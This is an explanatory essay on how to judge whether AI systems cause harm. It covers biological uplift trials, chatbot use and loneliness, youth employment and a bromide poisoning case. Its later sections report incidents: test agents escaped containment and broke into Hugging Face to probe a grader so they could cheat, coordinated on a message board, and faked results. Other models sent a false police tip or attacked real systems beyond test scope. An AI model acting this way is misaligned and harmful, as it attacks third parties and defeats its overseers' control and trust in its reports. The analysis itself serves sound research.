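Anthropic described a newer trial in its 2026 system card (safety report) for Claude Mythos Preview. Biologists with PhD-level training but no background in weapons had 16 hours to write a complete laboratory protocol for a difficult virology procedure. Twelve used the model with its safeguards removed, and six had only the internet. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

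Anthropic reports that the group with the model wrote "significantly better" protocols than the internet group, although the card's text gives no p-value and does not name the test. The protocols written with the model still had 4.3 critical failures on average. The best had two, and nobody in either group wrote a complete protocol. If the trial had measured only whether a protocol would work, the result would have been 0 of 12 against 0 of 6, which shows no uplift.

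The average quality of plans can improve a great deal before any plan works. As a simplified illustration, suppose a protocol is equally likely to fail at each of the 18 critical points and that these failures are independent.

| Average number of critical failures | Chance that a protocol has none |
|---|---|
| 6.6 | 0.03% |
| 4.3 | 0.7% |
| 1.8 | 15% |
| 0.9 | 40% |

The first row is the average for ten people who used an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. The third is the level Anthropic had said it would consider notable. From the first row to the second, the average falls by more than two failures, but 12 people would still be very unlikely to produce one working protocol. A further reduction of similar size makes success fairly common. These percentages show why a count of workable plans can stay at zero while a model improves, and then rise quickly. They are not estimates for the actual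 trial, because real failures are not independent.

Judging whether a plan is viable is a sufficiency test. It determines whether the model, the user's own knowledge, the internet and the time allowed were together enough to produce a workable plan, not whether the model would produce a weapon regardless of other conditions, which no model could do. The significance test determines whether the model made plans better on average. In Anthropic's trial, the model made plans better on average but the plans were still not viable, and these results do not contradict each other.

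Other trials have used versions of the same test. RAND multiplied each plan's biological and operational scores and took the square root, so that excellent logistics could not make up for hopeless biology. A plan with scores of 9 and 1 would get 3, rather than the ordinary average of 5. No plan in the exercise reached 7, the lowest score that counted as satisfactory. In the OpenAI study, a participant who missed an early step got no points for the later steps that depended on it. As Walsh points out, someone who made one early mistake and got everything else right could therefore score about the same as someone who found nothing.

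These measures reflect the danger better than an average does, as does completion of all the core tasks in the Active Site trial. But a small trial cannot establish that workable plans are rare. If none of 12 people produces a workable plan, the true rate could still be as high as 22%, at the 95% confidence level. The number of flaws in each protocol is better evidence that Anthropic's participants were not close to succeeding.

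The verdict also depends on who takes part. On Mackie's account, the model could be a necessary part of a sufficient set that also includes someone able to fix the last few flaws. Anthropic's participants could not do this, so the set was never complete. Experts might complete it, but they might also succeed without the model. In related tests, Anthropic found that experts could consistently write largely feasible plans, and it described the model as a "force-multiplier" for abilities people already have. Most of the experts who tested the model said it saved them meaningful time, but only two biologists rated it as highly as a knowledgeable specialist. For experts, the but-for question is whether they would have given up, or taken much longer, without the model.

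Anthropic measures uplift against what people could do with the tools available in 2023, when AI models were much weaker, so the result includes the total effect of several years of progress. Measuring what one new model adds requires a comparison with the previous model, which Anthropic also made by giving some participants Claude Opus 4.6.

Later evaluations still distinguish between helping and being enough. According to TNW's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a more recent Anthropic risk report says the company's models may give dangerous actors significant uplift but do not "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of a newer model, agrees that the model probably cannot replace the experts needed to develop a novel weapon, but notes that this judgement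 relies heavily on human evaluations that may have involved fewer than ten experts, with only three assessing chemical weapons. It calls for more experts and independent checks.

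## Population data on AI use, mental health and jobs

Uplift trials measure how much AI helps with a task, but the harm itself remains hypothetical. Loneliness, mental illness and unemployment have already happened to people who use AI or work in jobs it could affect, but it is hard to tell whether AI contributed. Much of the evidence is correlational because researchers cannot randomly assign AI to some occupations and not others.

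### Hill's nine viewpoints

Epidemiologists faced the same difficulty with smoking. In 1965 Hill listed nine "viewpoints" to consider before deciding that causation is the most likely explanation of an association.

| Viewpoint | Question | Can researchers check it for AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | How much more common is the outcome among the exposed? | Yes, where they have a comparison group |
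| Consistency | Do studies in different places, with different methods, agree? | Only partly, because studies are few and the models keep changing |
| Specificity | Does the exposure go with one particular outcome? | Rarely, because chatbots have many uses and loneliness has many causes |
| Temporality | Did the exposure come first? | Yes, with dated chat logs or payroll records |
| Biological gradient | Does more exposure go with more of the outcome? | Yes, but people usually choose their own dose |
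| Plausibility | Is there a believable mechanism? | Yes |
| Coherence | Does a causal reading fit what else is known about the outcome? | Partly for jobs, hardly yet for psychosis |
| Experiment | Does the outcome change when someone removes the exposure? | Yes for loneliness, not yet for psychosis or whole occupations |
| Analogy | Do similar exposures have similar effects? | Yes, for instance with social media |

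Hill did not intend his viewpoints on causation as "hard and fast rules of evidence", according to *Assessing causality in epidemiology*. *The missed lessons of Sir Austin Bradford Hill* criticizes how often they are taught as a checklist, although Hill gave no method for deciding when each is met or how many must be met. Only temporality is indispensable, since a cause cannot come after its effect.

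Hill's viewpoints help people judge how strong the evidence is after they have decided what they mean by "cause". They are not a fourth account of causation. Hill avoided defining a causal effect, although *The Bradford Hill considerations on causality* argues that he seems to have had a counterfactual idea in mind, close to the but-for test.

For AI, experiments are far more informative than plausibility and analogy, which are too easy to satisfy to be much use. For example, a chatbot could plausibly make people lonelier by replacing their friends, or less lonely by keeping them company at night.

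### Loneliness and time spent with a chatbot

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice of topic. They did not randomize how long people talked. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, with individual averages ranging from one minute to almost 28.

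The trial's best-known result is that people who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier at the end, socialised less and were more emotionally dependent on it. Although the trial was randomised, this finding is observational because participants chose how much they used the chatbot.

The link may be due to *reverse causation*, in which the supposed effect is really the cause. People may talk to a chatbot for longer because they are lonely. Fang and colleagues adjusted for each person's loneliness at the start, which deals with the simplest version of this problem but not with changes during the month. Suppose 100 of 1,000 participants fall out with a close friend in the second week, become lonelier, and so chat for ten minutes a day instead of five. By the end, the heaviest users are the loneliest, even if everyone started out equally lonely and chatting had no effect on anyone's loneliness.

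There is independent evidence that distress shapes how people use chatbots. In *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories*, Sehgal, Folk and colleagues (2026) studied 766 people, comparing those with at least moderate symptoms of depression to those without. Those with such symptoms had more conversations about loneliness, relationships and mental health, often late at night. An obvious explanation is that people want support when they are depressed, but the comparison cannot rule out that the conversations also deepened the depression.

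The randomised parts of the MIT trial are better evidence, but on a narrower question. After adjustment for time spent, people given either chatbot voice were slightly less lonely than people given text, and people assigned personal topics were slightly lonelier than people who chose their own. Every participant used a chatbot, so the trial cannot show whether using one makes people lonelier than not using one. Average loneliness fell a little over the four weeks, which Fang and colleagues say could be due to holidays or the season.

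The adjustment for time is also a problem. People with the engaging voice talked for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for people with text, so the type of chatbot affected how long they used it. Adjusting for time therefore holds fixed an effect of the exposure, which is the mistake in the earlier example where a chatbot caused crises through insomnia. If an engaging voice made people lonelier by keeping them talking, this analysis would hide that effect, while a comparison of the groups as assigned, with no adjustment for time, would include it.

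To find out whether heavy chatbot use causes loneliness, researchers could randomly assign how long people chat, for example by limiting half the volunteers to five minutes a day and asking the other half to chat for thirty. They would need to compare the groups as assigned, including people who ignored the instruction, because excluding them would let personal choice influence who is compared. A cheaper option is to survey people every week. If loneliness in one week predicts more chatting the next, and chatting does not predict later loneliness, the better explanation is that loneliness leads to heavier use.

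Following people for longer does not necessarily solve the problem. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform for conversations with invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Intensity of chatbot use at the start had no significant direct link to well-being a year later. The researchers did find an indirect link. Heavy users at the start tended to still be heavy users in the second survey, and heavy users in that survey had lower well-being and spent less time with other people.

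The second half of that chain relates three things that people reported in the same survey, so the year between the surveys does not establish which came first. Unhappy people who see few friends may turn to a chatbot, for example. Nearly two thirds of the original participants did not complete the second survey, and they may have differed from those who did.

### What happens when people stop using AI

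In the best test of reverse causation so far, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned 306 to give up AI assistants for two weeks and 319 to give them up for one day, and used software to block more than thirty assistants. Because assignment was random, loneliness could not have determined which group people were in.

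Loneliness fell by about 0.1 standard deviations more in the two-week group (p = 0.028, which implies a 95% interval of about 0.01 to 0.19). This effect is small. If the two groups started out alike, a random person from the two-week group would be less lonely than a random person from the other group about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. People in the two-week group also reported seeing more people in person, but neither their emotional state nor their broader well-being changed significantly.

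The result calls for caution because participants knew which group they were in and rated their own loneliness, so some may have reported what they thought the researchers hoped to find. Zhao and colleagues had the comparison group take a one-day break to try to reduce this problem. Loneliness was also one of three main outcomes, and the result would not be statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction for three tests, although they had preregistered a separate hypothesis about loneliness.

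The difference was still there two weeks after the experiment, but that result is less reliable because about 76% of the two-week group answered the follow-up survey, compared with 66% of the other group. If people who enjoyed the break were more willing to answer, the groups were no longer comparable.

On the probability-raising account, this experiment is moderate evidence that ordinary AI use makes people slightly lonelier on average. It does not support the idea that heavy use causes the harm, because people who used AI for longer each day did not benefit more from stopping (p = 0.97), although people who had held an account for longer did (p = 0.02). A reader who applied the account loosely to the MIT trial, treating any association as a raised probability, would attribute all of heavy users' loneliness to the chatbot and might recommend a daily time limit that would not help.

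On the strict account, chatbots do not cause loneliness, since people were lonely long before chatbots and many users are not lonely. Mackie's account fits the participants' explanations better. Most used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and about 8% of those who described how the two weeks had affected their social lives mentioned turning to other people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI. For them, using the chatbot may have been a necessary part of a set of conditions that also included having a colleague or friend they could ask. Another 42% reported little or no change. Someone with nobody to ask would presumably gain no company by giving up the chatbot, so an average effect of 0.1 may combine a noticeable effect on some people with none on others.

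### Counting users in crisis

In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of a mental-health emergency. About 0.07% of weekly users had conversations with signs of psychosis or mania, according to The Star (2025). OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. For every 100 million weekly users, that is about 70,000 and 150,000 people, respectively.

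The figures are useful for planning because they show how often ChatGPT has to respond well to someone in danger. They are not evidence that ChatGPT put anyone in danger. Calculating a risk ratio requires a comparison rate, and OpenAI published only the rate among users. Suppose 70 in 100,000 users show signs of psychosis or mania in a week. If 50 of the same 100,000 people would have shown them without ChatGPT, ChatGPT adds 20 cases. If 70 would have, it adds none, and if 90 would have, it prevents 20. The published count would be the same in all three situations.

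For the same reason, the small percentages don't prove that ChatGPT is safe. If ChatGPT had doubled the rate from 0.035% to 0.07%, it would have caused 35,000 extra cases a week among 100 million users.

Comparing OpenAI's figures with psychiatric surveys of the general population would not fill the gap. What a person types is not a diagnosis, and ChatGPT users differ from other people in age and other ways. Someone who is becoming ill may also use a chatbot much more, or stop using it. A weekly rate of 0.07% could mean anything from 0.07% a year, if the same people showed signs every week, to about 3.6% a year, if they were different people each week.

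When a condition is rare, even a low false-positive rate can make most flagged cases false alarms. Suppose 0.025% of users show signs of psychosis or mania, and a detector finds 80% of them but wrongly flags 0.05% of everyone else. It would flag 0.07% of users in total, and about 70% of those would be false alarms.

OpenAI reported that a newer version of its model gave far fewer undesirable replies in such conversations, but this doesn't show how the users fared afterward. The next time it changes the model, the company could get much better evidence by giving the new version to a random half of users a few months before the rest and comparing how often signs of crisis later appear in each half. The comparison would show whether the way a chatbot responds makes a difference, though not how users would fare without one.

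On the probability-raising account, the prevalence figures do not support a verdict either way, because they do not show even a correlation between AI use and harm. Reading the 0.07% as a count of people harmed is therefore a bigger mistake than treating a confounded correlation as causation.

Psychiatrists have proposed a mechanism that has the form of an INUS condition. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a user's existing vulnerability and pattern of use combine with features of chatbots, such as a tendency to agree with the user, to contribute to delusional thinking. If this is right, the average effect could be too small for most studies to detect, as with the ibuprofen advice when few patients had the partner conditions. Studies of people already at high risk of psychosis would have the best chance of finding an effect.

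*The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how patients use language models, concludes that existing reports cannot establish that chatbots cause psychosis or make it worse. Most of these reports describe single patients. One of them, *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, calls for studies that follow whole populations over time.

### The employment gap among young workers

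Economists studying jobs have a comparison group and much more data. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP that cover 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month. It sorts occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could in principle take over. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three.

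Employment in the exposed occupations was 0.89 of its earlier level, and in the rest it was 1.10. Dividing 0.89 by 1.10 gives about 0.81, which is the source of the headline figure: employment in the exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. Older workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap, which makes it unlikely that those occupations were simply in decline.

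The 19% gap compares young people's employment in exposed and less exposed occupations, so it doesn't measure the share of their jobs that AI destroyed, even if AI explains the whole gap. Suppose each group of occupations employs 100 young people, and ten of them move from exposed occupations to less exposed ones. The counts become 90 and 110, a gap of 18%, though nobody is out of work. Moves like this may have happened on a large scale, since total employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the sample fell by only about 2%. But employment grew in every older age group, so young people did fall behind.

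Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several rival explanations by holding other features of the occupations fixed. The table compares the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, for workers aged 22 to 25 in firms with records since 2018. The intervals are calculated from the published standard errors.

| Held fixed | Gap in employment growth (percentage points) | 95% interval |
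|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | −25.0 to −10.8 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −25.8 to −9.8 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −24.2 to −6.2 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 | −19.5 to +1.3 |
| All three | −8.0 | −19.2 to +3.2 |

Controlling for interest rates makes almost no difference to the estimate, although rates began to rise only months before ChatGPT appeared. Controlling for education halves the estimate, and it is hard to say which figure is right. If the pandemic harmed the skills of recent graduates, or demand for graduates fell for some other reason unrelated to AI, education is a confounder and the smaller figure is better. But AI is good at the kind of knowledge people learn from books and lectures, so an occupation's share of graduates may be little more than a second measure of its exposure to AI. Controlling for education would then remove part of the effect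 the researchers are looking for.

More payroll records would not settle this, because the calculation compares about 600 occupations regardless of how many people work in them. Graduates make up no more than 35% of workers in any of the least exposed occupations. As with the company that used its coding assistant only under tight deadlines, too few cases have one factor without the other.

The gap may also be this large only among ADP's customers, which tend to be larger firms. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations was 13.2 points in the payroll data but 2.2 points in a national census survey, and the interval for the survey estimate includes zero. The two sources match closely for professional, information and financial services and differ mainly for education, health and public administration. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey may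 explain some of the difference.

### Remote work as a rival explanation

In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) think that economists have blamed AI for a decline in junior hiring that remote work better explains. They analysed 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. The occupations most exposed to AI are largely the ones that people can do from home, with a correlation of 0.77 between the rankings of occupations on these two measures. Remote work could reduce junior hiring because new employees are harder to supervise remotely and learn more slowly.

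When Lambert and Schindler looked at suitability for remote work and exposure to AI separately, the two seemed to matter about equally. Occupations far apart on either factor differed by about five percentage points in how much the junior share of new hires had fallen by 2025. When they included both factors in one model, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply, often to a level they could not distinguish from zero. This is an example of screening off, because once we know how suitable an occupation is for remote work, also knowing its exposure to AI does little to help us predict junior hiring.

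Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated this analysis with the payroll data, and AI exposure still predicted a fall in junior hiring. The disagreement therefore seems to come from the data. Lambert and Schindler used online résumés and job advertisements and classified jobs by seniority, while the payroll study used age. The two factors are also hard to separate because their correlation is 0.77. By a standard formula, researchers need roughly two and a half times as many occupations to estimate either effect as precisely as they could with uncorrelated factors.

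Occupations with only one of the two factors are the most informative. Bank tellers, receptionists and office clerks cannot easily work from home, but AI could do many of their tasks. In the payroll data, young workers in exposed occupations fell behind even among jobs like these, and remote work does not obviously explain that. The decline is also concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to assist with them, and it is sharpest in states where people use Anthropic's chatbot the most. These patterns correspond to Hill's criteria of specificity and gradient, though states with heavy AI use may also have more remote work.

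The timing of the decline in junior hiring is evidence against AI being the only cause. The Harvard economist David Deming points out in Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* that the relative decline began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT was released. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that occupations exposed to AI had boomed during the pandemic and had only returned to their earlier position by November 2022. They have since fallen about 17 points below it. ChatGPT cannot have caused the initial decline, but it could have contributed to the fall after November 2022.

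Unemployment figures for recent graduates are weaker evidence than either study, because unemployment in one group can rise for many reasons. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment has risen over the past three years among both young graduates and young people without degrees, who are much less likely to work in exposed occupations. The institute infers that AI is probably not the cause of the weak labour market. This is reasonable for the general rise, but it does not explain why young workers in exposed occupations fared worse than those in other jobs. OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) describes a New York Fed analysis that, like Lambert and Schindler's, points to remote work as an explanation.

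On a loose reading of the probability-raising account, AI exposure is a cause because young workers do worse where it is high. By the same reasoning, suitability for remote work and a large share of graduates would also be causes, without any evidence that all three matter. Once researchers hold those other factors fixed, as Cartwright's rule requires, the payroll estimate is somewhere between a large decline and a slight gain. AI is probably reducing the hiring of young workers in some occupations, given the pattern among clerks and in automated work, but the data do not show by how much. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and do not claim a causal effect.

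On Mackie's account, remote work and AI could have acted together, which neither study's main estimates can capture. Deming suggests that remote work made junior office work easier for AI to take over by turning it into separate, written tasks. Some firms may then have stopped hiring juniors only because both changes had happened. As with smoking and drinking in the cancer figures, each factor would be responsible for most of the same cases, and a model that divides responsibility between them would mislead both sides.

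The strict account would reject both explanations, since young people struggled to find work in earlier recessions and many firms with AI and remote staff still hire them. The but-for test is hard to apply to any one graduate because the gap comes from firms hiring fewer young people, not from firms dismissing more of them. Most of the missing jobs were never offered to anyone, so a graduate who is out of work cannot show that she would have got one.

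## Incident reports and single cases

A single case can provide far more detail than population data, but it has no comparison group. Whoever judges it has to infer from those details what would have happened without the AI system.

### A poisoning after advice from ChatGPT

In August 2025 the doctors Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk published *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence*, about a 60-year-old man who came to hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him and soon began to hallucinate. He had bromism, or bromide poisoning, which is now rare. In the early 20th century, when sedatives often contained bromide, it played a part in nearly 10% of psychiatric admissions, according to BOOM's *Study Links ChatGPT Diet Advice To Rare Case Of Bromide Toxicity*. The man had worried about table salt (sodium chloride) and had asked ChatGPT how to remove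 chloride from his diet. For three months he replaced salt with sodium bromide that he bought online.

The doctors documented the poisoning well. The man's blood contained about 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, hundreds of times the normal level. But they never saw his ChatGPT conversation, so they had only his account of what it said. When they asked ChatGPT themselves what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide and gave no specific health warning. That makes his story believable but does not show what answer he received. The doctors thought he had probably read about replacing chloride for other purposes, such as cleaning.

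Some news reports dropped the uncertainty. In *60-year-old follows ChatGPT salt diet tips, ends up hospitalised for 3 weeks*, Palat states as fact that ChatGPT recommended sodium bromide.

On the strict account, ChatGPT did not cause the poisoning. Its answer was not sufficient, because the man still had to buy the bromide and eat it for months. It was not necessary for bromism in general either, since some medications and supplements also cause it (*Bromine and Bromism*, Psychiatric Times, 2025). Even the idea of using sodium bromide as table salt dates back to at least 1871, when a medical note, *Bromide of Sodium*, suggested giving it to patients with epilepsy on bread, butter and eggs.

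The but-for test is inconclusive here. The man was already determined to avoid chloride, so a web search might have led him to bromide anyway, but a warning that it is poisonous might have stopped him. The chat log would show what he read, but not what he would have done if he had read something else.

If ChatGPT did suggest bromide, its answer was plausibly an INUS condition, as were the man's fear of chloride, a willing seller and three months in which no doctor noticed. Giving up salt may have been another. *Salt Starvation in the Bromide Treatment of Epilepsy* (1902) reports that patients who ate less salt needed only half the usual dose of bromide.

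The case cannot show that ChatGPT makes bromism more common, because it gives no rate. But it is more informative than a heart attack in a ChatGPT user would be, because many users will have heart attacks whatever they read. Almost nobody gets bromism, so even a handful of cases after similar advice would be hard to dismiss as coincidence.

### How drug-safety reviewers grade a case

Reviewers of suspected drug reactions also have to judge single cases, and they have standard ways to do it. The World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre, which run an international drug-monitoring programme, sort cases into six categories. A "certain" case needs plausible timing, no other explanation, a plausible recovery after the patient stops the drug and, if necessary, a return of the reaction when the patient takes it again. A case is "probable" if other explanations are unlikely and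 the patient improved after stopping, and "possible" if the timing fits but something else could explain the reaction. The fourth category is "unlikely", and the last two are for reports with too little information.

The Naranjo scale, published in 1981, turns similar criteria into ten scored questions, with unknown answers counting as zero. A total of 9 or more means "definite", 5 to 8 "probable", 1 to 4 "possible", and 0 or less "doubtful". The table applies the scale to the bromide case twice, once for each link in the chain.

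| Question | Points for yes / no | Did bromide cause the psychosis? | Did ChatGPT cause him to take bromide? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are there earlier conclusive reports? | +1 / 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Did the event follow the exposure? | +2 / −1 | +2 | +2 |
| Did it improve when the exposure stopped? | +1 / 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Did it return when the exposure resumed? | +2 / −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Could something else have caused it? | −1 / +2 | +2 | −1 |
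| Did it return with a placebo? | −1 / +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Did tests find a toxic amount in the body? | +1 / 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Did it vary with the dose? | +1 / 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Had a similar exposure caused it before? | +1 / 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Does objective evidence confirm the event? | +1 / 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Total | | 8 (probable) | 2 (possible) |

Bromide scores well because doctors already know it causes such symptoms and can measure it in blood. The man had no history of mental illness, and he recovered after he stopped taking bromide. The doctors also gave him fluids and an antipsychotic, which might have helped, but he stayed well after they stopped the antipsychotic. The total could reach "definite" only if doctors exposed him to bromide again, which no doctor would do.

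The score for ChatGPT is low mainly because nobody can confirm the exposure or rule out other reasons for the man's choice. The scale was not designed for advice. A drug leaves the body after the patient stops taking it, but people remember what they have read, so stopping and restarting a chatbot is a poor test of whether a single piece of advice caused harm. It would be a better test for a harm that depends on continued use. Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) describe a patient with new-onset psychosis after chatbot use and note that it is unclear how often such cases are new illnesses rather than existing ones that got worse. A reviewer would want to know whether the delusions faded when the patient stopped using the chatbot and returned when the patient resumed.

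These grades express how sure a reviewer is, so they belong to the standard of proof. The questions used to assign them draw on several causal standards. Asking whether the patient recovered after stopping treatment is close to the but-for test, and asking about other explanations is like Mackie's requirement that no other sufficient set of conditions was present.

The whole causal chain is less certain than either of its links. Someone who is 95% sure that bromide caused the psychosis, and 60% sure that the man would not have taken it without ChatGPT, can be only 57% sure that ChatGPT caused the psychosis. That would satisfy a civil court, but the claim would fail if they were only 50% sure that he would not have taken bromide without ChatGPT.

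### What collections of incidents can show

The AI Incident Database, a public collection, defines an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system "is implicated". The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, requires that the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" a harm, such as an injury or damage to property. It classifies an event that could plausibly lead to an incident as a "hazard". (Laws that require companies to report incidents have definitions of their own.)

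The bromide case meets the database's definition as soon as someone alleges that the advice contributed to the poisoning. It meets the OECD's only if the advice did contribute, which nobody has established. A failed attack that harms no one can be an incident for the database but only a hazard for the OECD. Two collections could therefore report different totals for the same year even if they agreed on all the facts.

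A count of incident reports does not give the rate of harm. If reports of harmful medical advice double in a year while the number of people asking for such advice triples, the rate has fallen by a third. The count also depends on who is looking for incidents. According to Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*, Anthropic began searching its test transcripts in July 2026, after OpenAI admitted that its agents had hacked Hugging Face. Anthropic found attempts to get into government systems, and a false tip about a homicide that one of its models had sent to the Philadelphia police. The police had received the tip in July, but it was flagged as spam. A graph of incidents by date of disclosure would show a surge partly because of the search.

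A collection of incident reports can still prove that a kind of harm is possible, since one genuine case is enough. Uncertain reports can together provide strong evidence of this if they are independent. If each of ten reports has a 20% chance of being genuine, the chance that at least one is genuine is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. But if all ten rely on patients' memories of lost conversations, they may all be wrong for the same reason, and the chance could remain close to 20%. In that case, one report with a complete log would add more evidence than another ten without one.

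Collections of incident reports can also show how harms come about, which helps researchers decide what to test. For instance, METR grades incidents involving AI agents by how far the agent exceeded its instructions and how much it deceived people, according to its *June 2026 progress report* (2026).

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks over many steps, usually leave detailed logs. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws when agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had disabled some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and had intended each agent to work alone.

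METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents had used an improvised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had been given tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and they were looking for a way to cheat. They found one within hours but expected an automatic grader to read their transcripts and reject it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about this grader. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched on any such check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

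Most of the 700 agents were clearly not necessary, since hundreds of others were doing similar work. Even the agents with special roles may have been replaceable. One set up the main message board, but others had opened a different board about five hours earlier, and OpenAI reports that agents in its training runs had improvised one in May. Another agent found working Hugging Face credentials on 10 July and the first way into Hugging Face's systems the next morning, after which the share of active agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to more than 90%. That agent is the best candidate for a necessary cause of the break-in that morning. But agents had also found exposed Hugging Face credentials in May, so another might well have got in later that week.

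Early on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped at once, for reasons METR could not determine. They included all 11 that METR had identified as the attack's most important coordinators, and activity then fell sharply. The fall cannot be attributed only to the loss of the coordinators, because many ordinary agents stopped at the same moment and the attack had by then produced little of use to the agents. The remaining agents continued to gain access to Hugging Face's systems until 13 July, so the attack could continue without the coordinators, though they may have made it larger.

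Under the but-for test, perhaps none of the 700 agents caused the intrusion, although together they carried it out. Under the NESS test, an agent that supplied a needed step was a cause even if another agent would have replaced it. But an agent that joined late and only repeated what others had done might not count as a cause, because it may not have been a necessary part of any sufficient set of conditions.

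OpenAI's own decisions meet the but-for standard more easily. In late June, staff traced suspicious activity to the same kind of test, and the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop it. In early July, agents overloaded a shared service, and OpenAI found that they had taken control of it. OpenAI paused some tests, made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July. If it had not resumed, these agents would not have broken into Hugging Face that week. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

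Other parts of the set-up also contributed. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of its targets cannot be exploited in the intended way. OpenAI also launched tens of thousands of agents at once and let them share a service through which they could notice each other. METR thinks the safeguards OpenAI had disabled would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. These factors do not rule out the models as a cause. METR describes agents that recognised the attack was outside their task and joined anyway. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company considers the incident as much a failure of alignment (the models' own behaviour) as of security.

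The questions investigators agree to ask also limit what they can find. METR's agreement with OpenAI covered the agents' behaviour between 26 June and 13 July, and almost all the transcripts METR saw began on 7 July or later. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of safeguards and how the behaviour arose in training. In Mackie's terms, the test set-up was part of the causal field, so METR could explain what the agents did in that set-up but not why OpenAI was running it.

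Even detailed logs need checking. Agents had faked some of the recorded results in about 7% of the transcripts, though METR found only small, obvious tests. The logs were also too long for three people to read in six days, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. They did not catch the model lying, but they could not rule out that it had.

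### Rerunning an AI system

An AI system, unlike a person, can be put back in the situation it was in and run again with one factor changed. Suppose an agent deletes a customer's files after reading an ambiguous instruction. Investigators restore the system to the moment before it read the instruction, then run it 100 times with the ambiguous instruction and 100 times with a clear one. If it deletes the files in 30 of the ambiguous runs and 5 of the clear runs, the ambiguity raised the probability of deletion. The excess fraction is (30 − 5)/30, so the ambiguous wording was necessary for at least 83% of such deletions.

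To learn about the original deletion, the investigators could repeat that exact run with the same random numbers and change only the instruction. This comes close to applying the but-for test directly, but it requires complete control of the software. The same random numbers can also produce different words once the instruction changes, so the result may depend partly on technical details unrelated to the ambiguity.

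Reruns can also correct a mistaken explanation. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real systems during tests in which they had been told they had no internet access. It mostly blamed the test set-up, describing the events as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", according to Forkast. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* explains that this explanation relied on the models' written reasoning, in which they appeared to believe that the targets were simulated. In September, after rerunning parts of the transcripts and examining the models' internal activity, Anthropic added recklessness to its explanation and conceded that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

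METR could not rerun the main model from the Hugging Face incident, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access. Even with the model, a faithful rerun would need thousands of agents, several days and a copy of Hugging Face for them to attack. In the bromide case, researchers could ask ChatGPT the same question a thousand times and count the dangerous answers, but they could not observe what the man would have done after a different answer.

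Repeated runs also provide a total against which to count incidents, which incident collections lack. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that agents had acted outside the scope of a cybersecurity test in 10 of 122 runs, targeting real people and organisations. That is about 8% of runs, with a 95% interval of roughly 4% to 15%. The attempts failed and AISI knew of no real-world harm, according to its technical paper, quoted in Willison (2026).

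The 8% is an average over seven models, and it would have been different if AISI had run some of them more often. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions came from a single model, Anthropic's Mythos 5. The figure also depends on the test conditions. AISI had disabled some safeguards, deliberately given the agents internet access and not told them explicitly what they were forbidden to do online, according to Pinsent Masons, a law firm. AISI could learn which of these three conditions mattered by testing every combination of them. Running each of the eight combinations 100 times would take 800 runs.

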